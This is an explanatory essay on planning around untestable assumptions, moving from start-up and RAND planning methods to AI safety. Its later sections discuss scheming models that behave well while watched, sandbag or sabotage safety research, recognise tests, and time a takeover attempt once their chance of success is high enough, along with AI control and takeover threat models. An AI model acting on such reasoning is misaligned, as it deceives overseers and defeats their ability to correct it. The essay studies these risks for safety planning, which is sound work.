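# Assumptions about future AI systems that cannot be tested today

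## How business and military planners handle untested assumptions

Plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on claims about systems that nobody has built yet. For instance, a developer may plan to have people check a future model's output using a method that works on today's models. This assumes the method will still work on a far more capable model, which nobody can test until that model exists. AI safety researchers work with many such assumptions.

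Like AI planners, company founders and military staffs commit money and people based on beliefs they have not checked, and they have had written methods for doing so since the 1990s. With the business methods, founders find the belief that would ruin the plan if it were wrong and test it before spending much. The military method also covers beliefs that nobody can test in time. AI planners can borrow vocabulary from both, and researchers have tested the business approach in randomised trials, which is rare for management advice.

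### Leaps of faith

Eric Ries, an American entrepreneur, gave untested assumptions that a plan depends on their best-known name, "leap-of-faith assumptions", in *The Lean Startup* (2011). According to Derek Sivers's published notes on the book, Ries reserves the term for the riskiest parts of the plan, on which everything else depends. Ries singles out two that nearly every new company makes. The value hypothesis is that the product benefits the people who use it, and the growth hypothesis concerns how new customers will discover it. By Ries's account, Facebook's early investors had evidence for both while the company was still small, because more than half of its users came back every day and the site had spread fast through the first few colleges it reached.

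A founder without such evidence is supposed to get some quickly with what Ries calls a minimum viable product, the smallest product that will draw a real reaction from customers. In one of his examples, the founders of a laundry company in Bangalore put a household washing machine on the back of a pickup truck and parked on street corners for a week, which cost less than $8,000. The machine was mostly for show, and the staff washed the clothes elsewhere. The founders wanted to know whether people would hand over their laundry and pay, and people did. Some suspected that the truck would drive off with their clothes, so the company switched to a cart that looked more like a kiosk.

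Ries came to this view after a failure at IMVU, a chat start-up. He spent months making the product work with more than a dozen messaging networks, and then customers refused to use it. He concluded that the company might have learned the same thing by offering a download of a product that did not exist and seeing whether anyone wanted it.

### Releasing money as assumptions survive

Ries was building on *Discovery-Driven Planning*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan (1995) that offered large companies a way to plan ventures they knew very little about. Managers normally judge a plan by how close the results come to the forecast. McGrath (2008), in *Discovery Driven Planning*, calls this crazy when the forecast is mostly guesswork, because people then try to vindicate the forecast when they should be learning. McGrath also cites research by Russ Ackoff of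 the University of Pennsylvania, who found that an average company took about six weeks to forget half the assumptions behind an important decision.

Discovery-driven planning starts with a reverse income statement. An ordinary income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs to get profit, whereas here managers start with the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and work back to what would have to be true to earn it. *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* (Leavy, 2009), a review of a later book by McGrath and MacMillan, retells their example of a toy shop in Sacramento, where this method makes the plan look doubtful before the owner has spent any money. If the owner wants $250,000 a year before tax and half of revenue is left after expenses, the shop must take in $500,000. At $25 a toy, that means selling 20,000 toys, and at two toys per customer, it means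 10,000 buyers. Sacramento had about 60,000 children under nine, so the shop would need one buyer for every six of them. If only one visitor in five buys anything, 50,000 people a year would have to pass through 3,100 square feet of floor, most of them just before the holidays.

McGrath does the same calculation for a business graduate who wants to earn $120,000 a year walking dogs. With $30,000 in costs and customers paying $340 a month per dog for a daily one-hour walk, the graduate would need about 37 dogs.

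Every figure in such a statement is a guess, and the next tool is a list of those guesses, covering price, demand, competitors, production and so on. The managers attach each assumption to a checkpoint, an event at which they will learn whether it holds, such as a prototype, a market test, a pilot plant or a first paying customer. They also tie funding to the checkpoints. MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that managers should invest very little at first, when they are likely to be wrong, and more only as the assumptions hold up. At each checkpoint the managers may continue the project, redirect it or close it. Leavy compares the arrangement to buying an option, since each payment buys the right to continue without any obligation to do so.

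The worked example in the 1995 article is Kao, a Japanese soap maker that went into floppy disks. According to *Kao Corporation*, a company history, researchers studying face powders found a way of dispersing fine particles that also suited the magnetic particles on a disk. Kao therefore had the chemistry but lacked experience of the disk business, where a company in its position has to guess. McGrath and MacMillan used the case to show managers, step by step, how to make such guesses explicit.

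Kao's American subsidiary, founded in 1985, was the largest North American maker of 3.5-inch disks by 1990 but had never been consistently profitable. Disk prices kept falling, and Kao left the business in 1998. The Shashi's *Full withdrawal from floppy disks* praises the company for leaving before it began losing money, which is hard to reconcile with the American subsidiary's results. In any case, Kao entered the market ten years before the article describing the method appeared, so its story illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works.

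MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton that managers should work out how they would leave a project before they enter it. If leaving would do great harm to customers, suppliers or employees, they should not begin, because his approach depends on being able to fail cheaply.

### Planning when the answer is decades away

From the late 1980s, staff at RAND, an American research institute, helped the US Army think about how it would fight up to 30 years ahead. Army planners could not test their assumptions about a war in 2020 with a minimum viable product, as a business might. They had been extending present trends into one most likely future, which is reasonable while the world is stable, but then the Soviet empire collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed that planners start from their existing plan and identify its assumptions, which they defined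 as any assertions about the future on which an organisation's present plans or operations rest.

James Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on the method, explains its five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio.

Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. A plan for two people to have dinner outside on Friday, for example, assumes that both are free, the restaurant has a patio table, the evening will be warm, the car will start, and the bill will be affordable.

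Next the planner picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. For any dinner for two, the assumption that the other person is free is load-bearing. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody wrote down. In Dewar's example, the planner never wonders whether the guest eats seafood.

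The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that an assumption is weakening or has failed. One signpost is the guest declining the invitation, which ends the plan. Another is a Friday morning forecast of rain that evening, which leaves time to move the table indoors.

Shaping actions come fourth. These are steps to make an assumption more likely to hold. The planner can reserve the table and put petrol in the car, but cannot change the weather.

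The last step is to find hedging actions, things to do now in case an assumption fails anyway. The planner imagines that the car has already broken down and works out what would have helped, such as asking the neighbour a few days earlier about borrowing theirs. In Dewar's example, taking the car to the garage is shaping, while arranging another way to reach the restaurant is hedging.

None of these steps requires a test, so a planner can watch, shape and hedge an assumption that will stay open for 30 years. That is why the military vocabulary suits AI better than the start-up vocabulary. Dewar gives an example from 1987, when the RAND team noticed that a proposed Army doctrine depended, without stating it, on the United States keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Nobody could have tested that assumption, but the Army revised the doctrine to acknowledge openly that the lead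 mattered.

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works. Its inventors, Dewar and colleagues, wrote that nothing in the short term could prove a planning method, and that the general test was whether planners found it useful. Dewar's later evidence consists largely of stories. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on an endless boom, and the market turned before the company had fully thought through a downturn. Such a story shows that outsiders can spot a hidden assumption, but not that companies using the method do better than companies without it.

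The 1993 report also warns that a signpost must be unambiguous, and that planners must make sure nobody has deliberately produced it to mislead them. The start-up literature has no similar warning. Army planners need one because an army has opponents who would like it to believe its assumptions are safe.

### What the trials found

The business approach has better evidence. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. Every founder received ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught half of them to work like scientists, by forming a theory of why the business should succeed, deriving hypotheses from it and testing them rigorously. The rest followed their own judgement. Over about a year, the founders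 taught the scientific approach performed better and changed direction more often.

That was a small sample. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three more trials and pooled all four, for a total of 759 firms. The same instructors taught the treatment and control groups the same planning tools and the same techniques of interviewing, surveying and experimenting. The only difference was that the treatment groups were also taught to tie these to a theory. One founder who was taught to do this, a seller of consumer electronics in London, theorised that customers cared about solving a problem and not about specifications. He tried advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

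The table gives the difference between trained and untrained firms in each trial. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Change in share of firms that ended their project | Change in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = .647) | +€10,799 (p = .125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = .044) | +€1,517 (p = .136) |
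| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = .084) | +€3,254 (p = .027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = .035) | +€12,228 (p = .164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = .001) | +€6,999 (p = .030) |

Trained founders gave up more often, which is the clearest result, and they gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier. The first trial's finding about changes of direction did not hold in its original form. In the pooled data, trained firms did not make radical changes (a new kind of customer or a new offer to customers) more often overall. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

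The evidence on revenue is weaker. Many of the firms earned nothing during the study and one added nearly €1.5 million, so a few firms can change the average substantially. When each location is analyzed separately, only Turin shows a gain that can be distinguished from chance. The researchers count an early exit as a good outcome because, they argue, it saves founders from wasting years on a bad idea. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned.

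Other trials had roughly similar results. Bocconi University describes one with 308 Italian founders in which those trained to think like scientists quit sooner and had higher average revenue than those trained to think like designers. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, found that Tanzanian agribusiness owners whose training combined theory with evidence performed better than those given a different training. However, Novelli and Spina (2021), in *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, found in a British trial that the training helped firms with a well-developed business, while trained firms at an earlier stage had worse short-term results than untrained ones.

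Teaching people to test their assumptions changes what they do, mainly by leading them to abandon plans. How much more money they make as a result is less certain.

### What the venture methods take for granted

The founders worked under conditions so ordinary in business that venture planners seldom need to spell them out. The first was that they could test their assumption, because the people whose behaviour was in question already lived in Bangalore and the founders could drive to a street corner and watch them.

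The test was also affordable, at a week's work and a few thousand dollars, and failing it would have been survivable. About a third of the firms in the four pooled trials ended their projects during the study, and their founders were free to try something else. MacMillan's rule against entering a venture one cannot leave is meant to keep failure survivable. The rule implies that the method should not be used otherwise, and it gives no further help to a planner who cannot decline the venture.

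The laundry customers in Bangalore were not trying to convince the start-up that its business model was sound. Ries does know that people can give misleading answers. He distrusts surveys because customers often cannot say in advance what they want, so he recommends observing what they do. Observation works on people who are mistaken about themselves, but much less well on a subject that notices the observer and has a reason to behave differently while being watched.

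### Two assumptions about future AI

The way developers make language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, helps explain how AI strains these conditions. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, correcting the numbers along the way. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human or automated judges prefer and correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. This process selects for good behaviour rather than specifying it line by line, and developers cannot fully tell from the numbers why the model behaves as it does. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that the training did not cover.

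Two assumptions will serve as examples throughout. The first is that a given oversight method will work on much stronger models. Training by reward works only as well as the model's work is judged, and people judge poorly once that work is beyond them. Researchers therefore develop scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, a second model looks for flaws in what the first one wrote. Researchers can try these methods on current models, but the assumption is about the target system, the future AI system that the plan is meant to make safe.

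The second assumption is "the models will not scheme". Scheming is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming model might behave well while its developers examine it so that they will release it or give it more authority. Unlike a laundry company testing its business assumptions, the developers may be testing something that is trying to pass, which is the situation behind RAND's warning about misleading signposts.

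That an oversight method will work on the target system and that models will not scheme are both leap-of-faith assumptions. Both are also load-bearing for a developer that relies on human oversight and on the good faith of its models. If the oversight method fails on the target system, the developer no longer knows whether it is rewarding good work or work that merely looks good. If the models scheme, good behaviour in testing is no longer a reason to trust them. The developer can still take shaping actions, such as training models to be honest about what they are doing. It can also hedge, for instance by limiting a model's access so that a hidden objective, if one exists, would do less damage.

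## What makes an assumption about future AI untestable today

A developer would like to test both of these assumptions as the laundry founders tested theirs, with a quick trial before spending much money. A trial is informative only if it is likely to give different results depending on whether the assumption is true or false. An assumption about a target system is testable today if a developer can now run an informative trial that covers the whole assumption, that the developer can afford, and that doesn't cause the harm the plan should prevent. Assumptions that nobody has confirmed fall into five cases, all of which people tend to call "untested".

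Some assumptions could be tested today but haven't been. For example, a developer may assume that a filter for dangerous chemistry questions works as well in Swahili as in English. Nobody has tested this, though it would take only a few weeks.

Some assumptions are too expensive to test. For example, a developer may assume that determined criminals will not get past a model's safeguards. It could learn more by paying thousands of experts to attack the model for years, but in practice it uses a red team, a small group that tries to break the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people at most mental work. It suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real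 attackers may try much harder than a red team.

Many assumptions can be tested only in part. In business, only a full launch can show that people will buy a product at the asking price. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Test Your Assumptions* therefore advises founders to split such an assumption into smaller ones. The founders of Rent the Runway, which rents out designer dresses, sent pictures of dresses to 1,000 prospective customers. For the price of a bulk mailing, they learned from the enthusiastic response that people would rent a dress they had seen only in a picture.

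Developers can test some other assumptions only in situations where a failure would cause the harm they want to avoid. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not safely find out by exploding one, so they ruled it out by calculation. AI developers have no theory of trained neural networks that would support a similar calculation.

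Finally, some assumptions stay untestable even when the target system already exists, because a system that violates them could still pass the test. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. It found initial evidence that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage the research. But it acknowledged that it might not catch a model that was, since such a model might act only when highly confident of going undetected.

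By Bayes' rule, passing a test is evidence against scheming only if a scheming model is less likely to pass than an honest one. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model does not scheme, which is odds of 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the chance that an honest model passes, divided by the chance that a scheming model passes. If an honest model passes 95% of the time and a scheming model 20% of the time, the odds rise to 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the model does not scheme. If a scheming model also passes 95% of the time, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

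### Splitting the two examples

Researchers can partly test the assumption that an oversight method will work on much stronger models. In Shah and colleagues' version of the flaw-finding method, two copies of a model criticise each other's work for a human judge. Researchers can already plant errors in a piece of work and measure whether these criticisms help the judge catch more of them. They can also check whether a model learns to write errors that fool the judge, and whether the results improve or worsen between small current models and large ones.

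Researchers cannot yet check whether a human judge could follow a debate between two copies of an AI system that are far more capable than the judge. They also cannot check whether the copies would expose each other's flaws or keep quiet about them. DeepMind's researchers think debate could work for moderately stronger systems even if it would not work on a superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious about safeguards in general, and says it is unclear whether current ones will be effective enough for more capable systems.

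Part of what cannot be tested today will become testable once the target system exists, because developers will be able to try the method on problems whose answers they already know. On problems that nobody can check, a failed method may look the same as a working one until somebody acts on a bad answer and causes harm.

Developers can also test parts of the assumption that "the models will not scheme" now. They can check whether current models act covertly in staged situations, and they can measure whether a model could do severe harm if it tried. A model that lacks the ability is safe for now whatever its objectives, although Shah and colleagues warn that this argument may soon stop applying. To test a safeguard in case the assumption is false, developers can instruct or train a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for sabotage and see whether their monitoring stops it.

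The remaining assumption is that a future model that behaves well in every test does so because it has no hidden objective. Tests cannot confirm this, because a model that was hiding an objective would also pass them, and more easily if it could recognise a test. This assumption is linked to the one about oversight, because a scheming model could cooperate with an oversight method during trials and undermine it afterwards.

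### The cheapest order for testing

The advice to test the riskiest assumption first can be made mathematically precise. Suppose that a plan works only if all its assumptions hold, that they are independent (learning about one reveals nothing about the others), that every test gives the right answer, and that testing stops at the first failure. Let c be the cost of testing an assumption and p the chance that it passes. Testing in increasing order of c/(1 − p) then gives the lowest average total cost. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the mathematics, traces this result to a 1972 paper by R. Butterworth.

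The proof compares two neighbouring tests. If test 1 runs first, the expected cost is c₁ + p₁c₂, because the developer pays for test 2 only if test 1 passes. If test 2 runs first, the expected cost is c₂ + p₂c₁. Running test 1 first is cheaper when c₁(1 − p₂) < c₂(1 − p₁), which rearranges to c₁/(1 − p₁) < c₂/(1 − p₂). Swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected cost of the tests before and after them, so the same comparison can sort a list of any length.

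Suppose assumption A takes one month to test and has a 50% chance of passing, while B takes six months and has a 90% chance. Dividing the length of each test by its chance of failure gives the average amount of testing needed to find one failure among similar assumptions, which is 1/0.5 = 2 months for A and 6/0.1 = 60 months for B. A has the lower ratio, so it goes first. Testing A first takes 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 months on average, while testing B first takes 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 months.

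MIT Sloan Management Review gives founders nearly the same formula: multiply the severity of a failure by its probability, divide by the cost of finding out, and start with the highest score. When all failures are equally severe, the two formulas rank them in the same order.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applies the idea to research projects in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. In one example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Dividing each task's time by its chance of failure gives 300 minutes for the easy task and 400 for the hard one, so the easy task goes first. But if a failure can show up partway through a task, it is slightly better to start with the hard task, because its likelier failure tends to show up early. Steinhardt admits that the probabilities are made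 up and that in practice researchers can only sort tasks into rough groups.

Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for tests is NP-complete when their results depend on one another, which means that computer scientists don't expect any method to solve every large case quickly. The same is true when some tests must wait for others, as tests on a target system must wait for somebody to build it. When tests can give wrong answers, the planner must also assign a penalty to mistakes or limit their probability.

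The greater difficulty for AI is that an assumption with no available test has infinite c. Its ratio is therefore infinite, and it goes last however much the plan depends on it. Suppose the plan above also depends on C, which has a 20% chance of being true and no test. The plan starts with a 9% chance of success (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). If A and B both pass, after seven months of work, the chance rises to 20% and stays there. Weighting by severity does not help, because any finite severity divided by an infinite c is zero. Steinhardt's summary is "De-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute", which exempts C because testing it is not feasible.

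The rule is a reasonable way to save money on testing, since a developer gains nothing by scheduling a test that does not exist, but it doesn't help decide whether to go ahead with C unresolved. It is also a reason to split assumptions, because any testable part of C has its own finite ratio and may belong early in the testing order.

### Why a passed test can mislead

The rule also presupposes that an assumption is true if it passes its test. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave four reasons to doubt this for AI in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He wishes AI safety were like car safety. Car makers crash-test cars and let drivers try them on quiet roads, which reveals most faults. A fault they miss usually causes a few accidents and a recall.

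Karnofsky calls the difficulty of telling good behaviour from skilled concealment the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many rivals failed drug tests, and investigators did not conclude that he had doped until more than five years after his last win. Suppose developers notice that a model sometimes deceives them, change its training, and then find fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when it would get caught.

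When a test is fallible, the denominator in the ordering rule should be the chance that the test exposes a failure. If a scheming model always passes, that chance is zero even when scheming is likely, so a test that takes few resources to run can also have an infinite ratio.

The King Lear problem is that a model might behave well only while people can retrain it or shut it down. In Shakespeare's play, two daughters flatter the king while he is deciding who gets his kingdom and show their contempt once they have it. Karnofsky compares the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and by working out how the cheating device operated. Developers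 can't safely run the equivalent of a road test on a model, because they would have to give it a real chance to disempower humanity.

Karnofsky's other two reasons apply even if a model has no bad intentions. The lab mice problem is that the systems available for study are too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers, as if doctors had to learn human medicine only from mice. Karnofsky expected this to be temporary, and it has already eased, since the UK institute could test models for sabotage while they did realistic research work. But Karnofsky worried that by the time suitable systems existed, companies might be copying and deploying them too fast for anyone to learn much.

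The first contact problem is that AI may become far more capable than people, and experience with roughly human-level systems may be a poor guide to these later ones. Such systems might reason with concepts that people cannot grasp, or coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another. Even an honest model could then produce work that defeats the oversight method, so solving scheming would leave part of the oversight assumption unresolved.

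These analogies do not show how likely any of the failures is, and Karnofsky does not claim that the problems are permanent. If researchers could read a model's objectives from its internal workings, a scheming model would no longer pass their tests, and the assumption that models will not scheme would become testable. Researchers cannot do this yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) advises treating a model's complete set of learned goals as impossible to inspect or list, because the necessary techniques do not exist and behavioural tests are inadequate.

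### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Developers do not always write down their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0% for evidence that the processes were sufficient. The assessors wanted to see, for example, what the company assumed about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

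DeepMind states its assumptions much more explicitly. Shah and colleagues list five core assumptions about how AI will develop, along with each one's supporting evidence and implications. The last column of the table shows which of the cases above each assumption falls under.

| DeepMind's assumption | What DeepMind does as a result | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach, in which systems learn and search with ever more computing power and data | Designs safeguards that fit current training methods | Testable only in part |
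| AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Uses AI to help with oversight, without relying on people alone | Testable only in part |
| The arrival date of highly capable AI is uncertain and could be before 2030 | Favours safeguards that it could put in place quickly | Testable now, by comparing forecasts |
| AI that does research could speed up AI progress, which would speed up research further | Plans to give AI a growing share of safety work | Testable only in part |
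| Capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort rise gradually | Prepares for foreseeable capabilities and tests its approach as they arrive | Testable only once failure could already do harm |

The assumption that the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain is the easiest to check because it concerns present knowledge. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That estimate was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys supports the assumption.

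Developers can test the assumptions about the current approach, the human ceiling and acceleration partly against the past, and later events will test the rest. The best chess program's rating in 2024 implied that it would score about 98.8% against the strongest human player in history, so there is no human ceiling in chess, though this alone doesn't show that there is none in other work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* accepts as broadly true that capability has grown with computing power and data so far, but questions whether this will continue all the way to superintelligence.

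The consequences of a wrong assumption also depend on how it is wrong. If AI progress stalls, much of DeepMind's research loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a different approach to building AI replaces the current one, DeepMind's researchers say they would need to fundamentally reconsider their plan. If AI does not surpass human ability, or its progress does not accelerate, they would mostly have prepared for something that did not happen.

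Continuity is different because DeepMind relies on it to catch its other mistakes. If capabilities grow in modest steps, researchers can try their methods at each step and notice when an assumption starts to fail. Shah and colleagues offer fairly good evidence that capabilities have grown this way so far. Forecasts of broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by at most 20 percentage points, and the researchers found only a few tasks on which a model had gone straight from guessing to above 90% accuracy. But this evidence covers only steps that developers have already taken. They find out whether the next step is modest by training the next system, and if it isn't, they already have a system that their safeguards were not built for. If AI jumped from chatbots to systems that make all human work obsolete, the researchers think they would very likely have missed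 some major problem.

None of the five assumptions is a case where a failing system would pass the test, since a trend in computing power has no objective to hide. Assumptions of that kind concern the models themselves, and DeepMind deals with them elsewhere in its plan. In case models scheme, it treats each one as a possibly disloyal employee, with limited access and constant monitoring. However, it also expects AI systems to eventually take over aligning their successors, which Shah and colleagues say is possible only if training an aligned model succeeds. Monitoring might prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it would not make the model do its best on safety research, and people may be unable to tell whether it had sabotaged the work. At that stage, DeepMind's plan too depends on the assumption that the models will not scheme.

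## The argument that tests on weaker systems cannot settle the question

DeepMind's researchers hope to catch their mistakes by rechecking their methods at each modest step in capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can check one of those steps beforehand, however small it is. They made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a ban on building superintelligence, and expanded it in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when no AI system could kill everyone. "After" begins when some system, or group of systems, could do so if it chose to. Developers have to align the system Before in a way that still holds After.

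The argument runs as follows:

1. Some future AI systems could do irreversible harm if they tried.
2. Every test so far has been on systems that could not.
3. The two kinds of system differ in ways that affect how they behave.
4. So passing the earlier tests does not show that a safety method will work on the later systems.

### Could any system do irreversible harm?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the first premise more precisely in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. The first critical try comes when an AI first has this advantage, and developers may not know that this has happened. From then on, human survival depends on the AI's choices rather than on the limits of its abilities.

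The advantage need not belong to a single system. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of it and thinks people could avoid some of them.

| Form of the advantage | How humans would lose control | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent takes over alone | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents take over together | Harder, because people may need some agents to hold others in check, though cutting off communication between them would help |
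| Correlated, short term | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication does not prevent it |
| Correlated, long term | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than in the short term, because people have time to correct each case |

If harm builds up slowly, people may be able to recover from it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that treating takeover as a single event obscures the fact that it requires several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, which models will probably acquire at different times. If alignment is failing, he expects harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, with many bad outcomes well before anything like extinction.

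However, slow harm can also be hard to reverse. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. A laboratory trial could not have shown this, because the damage took decades of widespread use to appear. Countries eventually gave up leaded petrol, but a stronger effect of the same kind would impair the people who had to notice it. A society that had gradually handed its infrastructure to AI systems might also not be able to tell when it had lost the power to take it back.

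Barak grants that once models are deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could do almost unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once, but he disputes that the world would reach that point without warning. The first premise therefore holds as a claim about what future systems could do, unless people deliberately keep AI from reaching that position. Carlsmith thinks people should at least try to ensure that no single system ever reaches it.

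### Is there a line to cross?

Yudkowsky and Soares assert the second premise without offering evidence. It is a claim about the present that will stop being true, perhaps without anyone noticing. If some system could already take over but has not done so, its developers have passed a critical try without knowing it.

Barak objects that there is no single line between Before and After. Developers already use AI systems for real work, and the tasks these systems do will grow from ones that take minutes to ones that take days, then months. A model might do an intern's job, then a senior employee's, and later manage teams of other models. At each stage, developers will have seen the earlier problems and need to handle only the next one. For catastrophe to arrive without warning, every generation of models would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.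 Barak finds that very unlikely, especially with many copies of models from several companies in use, because some would get caught. He also doubts that a method could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run, as happens in the book's story.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barak's essay that gradual progress "does not change the need to generalize". He argued that developers can watch a method fail on a weaker system and learn from it, but a failure on a sufficiently powerful one would kill them. On his view, even if capabilities increase slowly, developers still have to handle the powerful systems using what they learned from the weaker ones.

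Another commenter showed how gradual progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, the AI knows this, and it will try once the chance reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and attempts a takeover on the 23rd. A careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would probably survive and be able to study the attempt. But if the AI's threshold were 99%, the same trick would lead it to try when its real chance was 94%. The company would not know the threshold, or even whether the AI decided in this way.

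Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI, described a similar gap in the same discussion. In his scenario, scheming models above some capability level X can reliably avoid detection, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Greenblatt calls this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

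The steps may not be small, either. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of arguments about sudden gains in capability, raises the possibility that the transition comes in a single new training run, started from scratch with a better learning algorithm. Barak answers that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, it is probably further away, and developing the current kind of AI is less risky.

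Barak gives good reasons to expect warnings, but he admits that developers might explain them away or fail to fix the underlying problems. The risk also accumulates over a series of short extrapolations. If a safety method has a 98% chance of still working after each increase in capability, it has an 82% chance of still working after ten increases and a 49% chance after 35. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs the method along the way. The odds would be much better if developers found and fixed each failure, and worse if models were becoming better at hiding failures.

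### Would the difference affect behaviour?

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his conduct there is poor evidence of what he would do with a real army. This is Karnofsky's King Lear problem, except that an AI's abilities would also grow, while Bob's stay the same.

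A developer might try to avoid this problem by studying the AI's mind and predicting what it would think if it really had the chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a prediction depends on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and that this theory would first be fully tested when an AI had a real opportunity to take over.

Another proposal is to convince a model that it could seize power and train it until it reliably declines. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, which is not the dangerous kind. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different situation from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Developers would still have tested their method only before any AI could actually seize power.

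In *Distinguishing test from training*, Soares (2022) argues that a superintelligence would see through such a trick. He asks readers to imagine a copy of their own mind being run through a series of simulations by slow-witted aliens, and to consider how that copy would recognise the real world. For an AI, the real world would be the first place with far more computing power than the AI itself, and the AI could confirm this with physical experiments. It would also be the first place where the AI's brilliant stock trades were followed by a billion human-level trades within a day. Soares concedes that developers could in principle defeat every such check by altering the AI's mind, but he thinks anyone who understood the AI well enough to do that could use the same knowledge to build a safe one.

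Carlsmith agrees that developers should not count on fake opportunities. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) says that if they worked in general, they would go a long way towards solving the problem, because developers could see how an AI would act in dangerous situations without creating any. He sees some hope in acting directly on the model's internal workings, which would be more like inducing a hallucination than building a convincing fake environment. Adding random noise to those workings might also reveal tendencies that a model was hiding. Tests on models that do believe the fake give developers real information, but only about those models.

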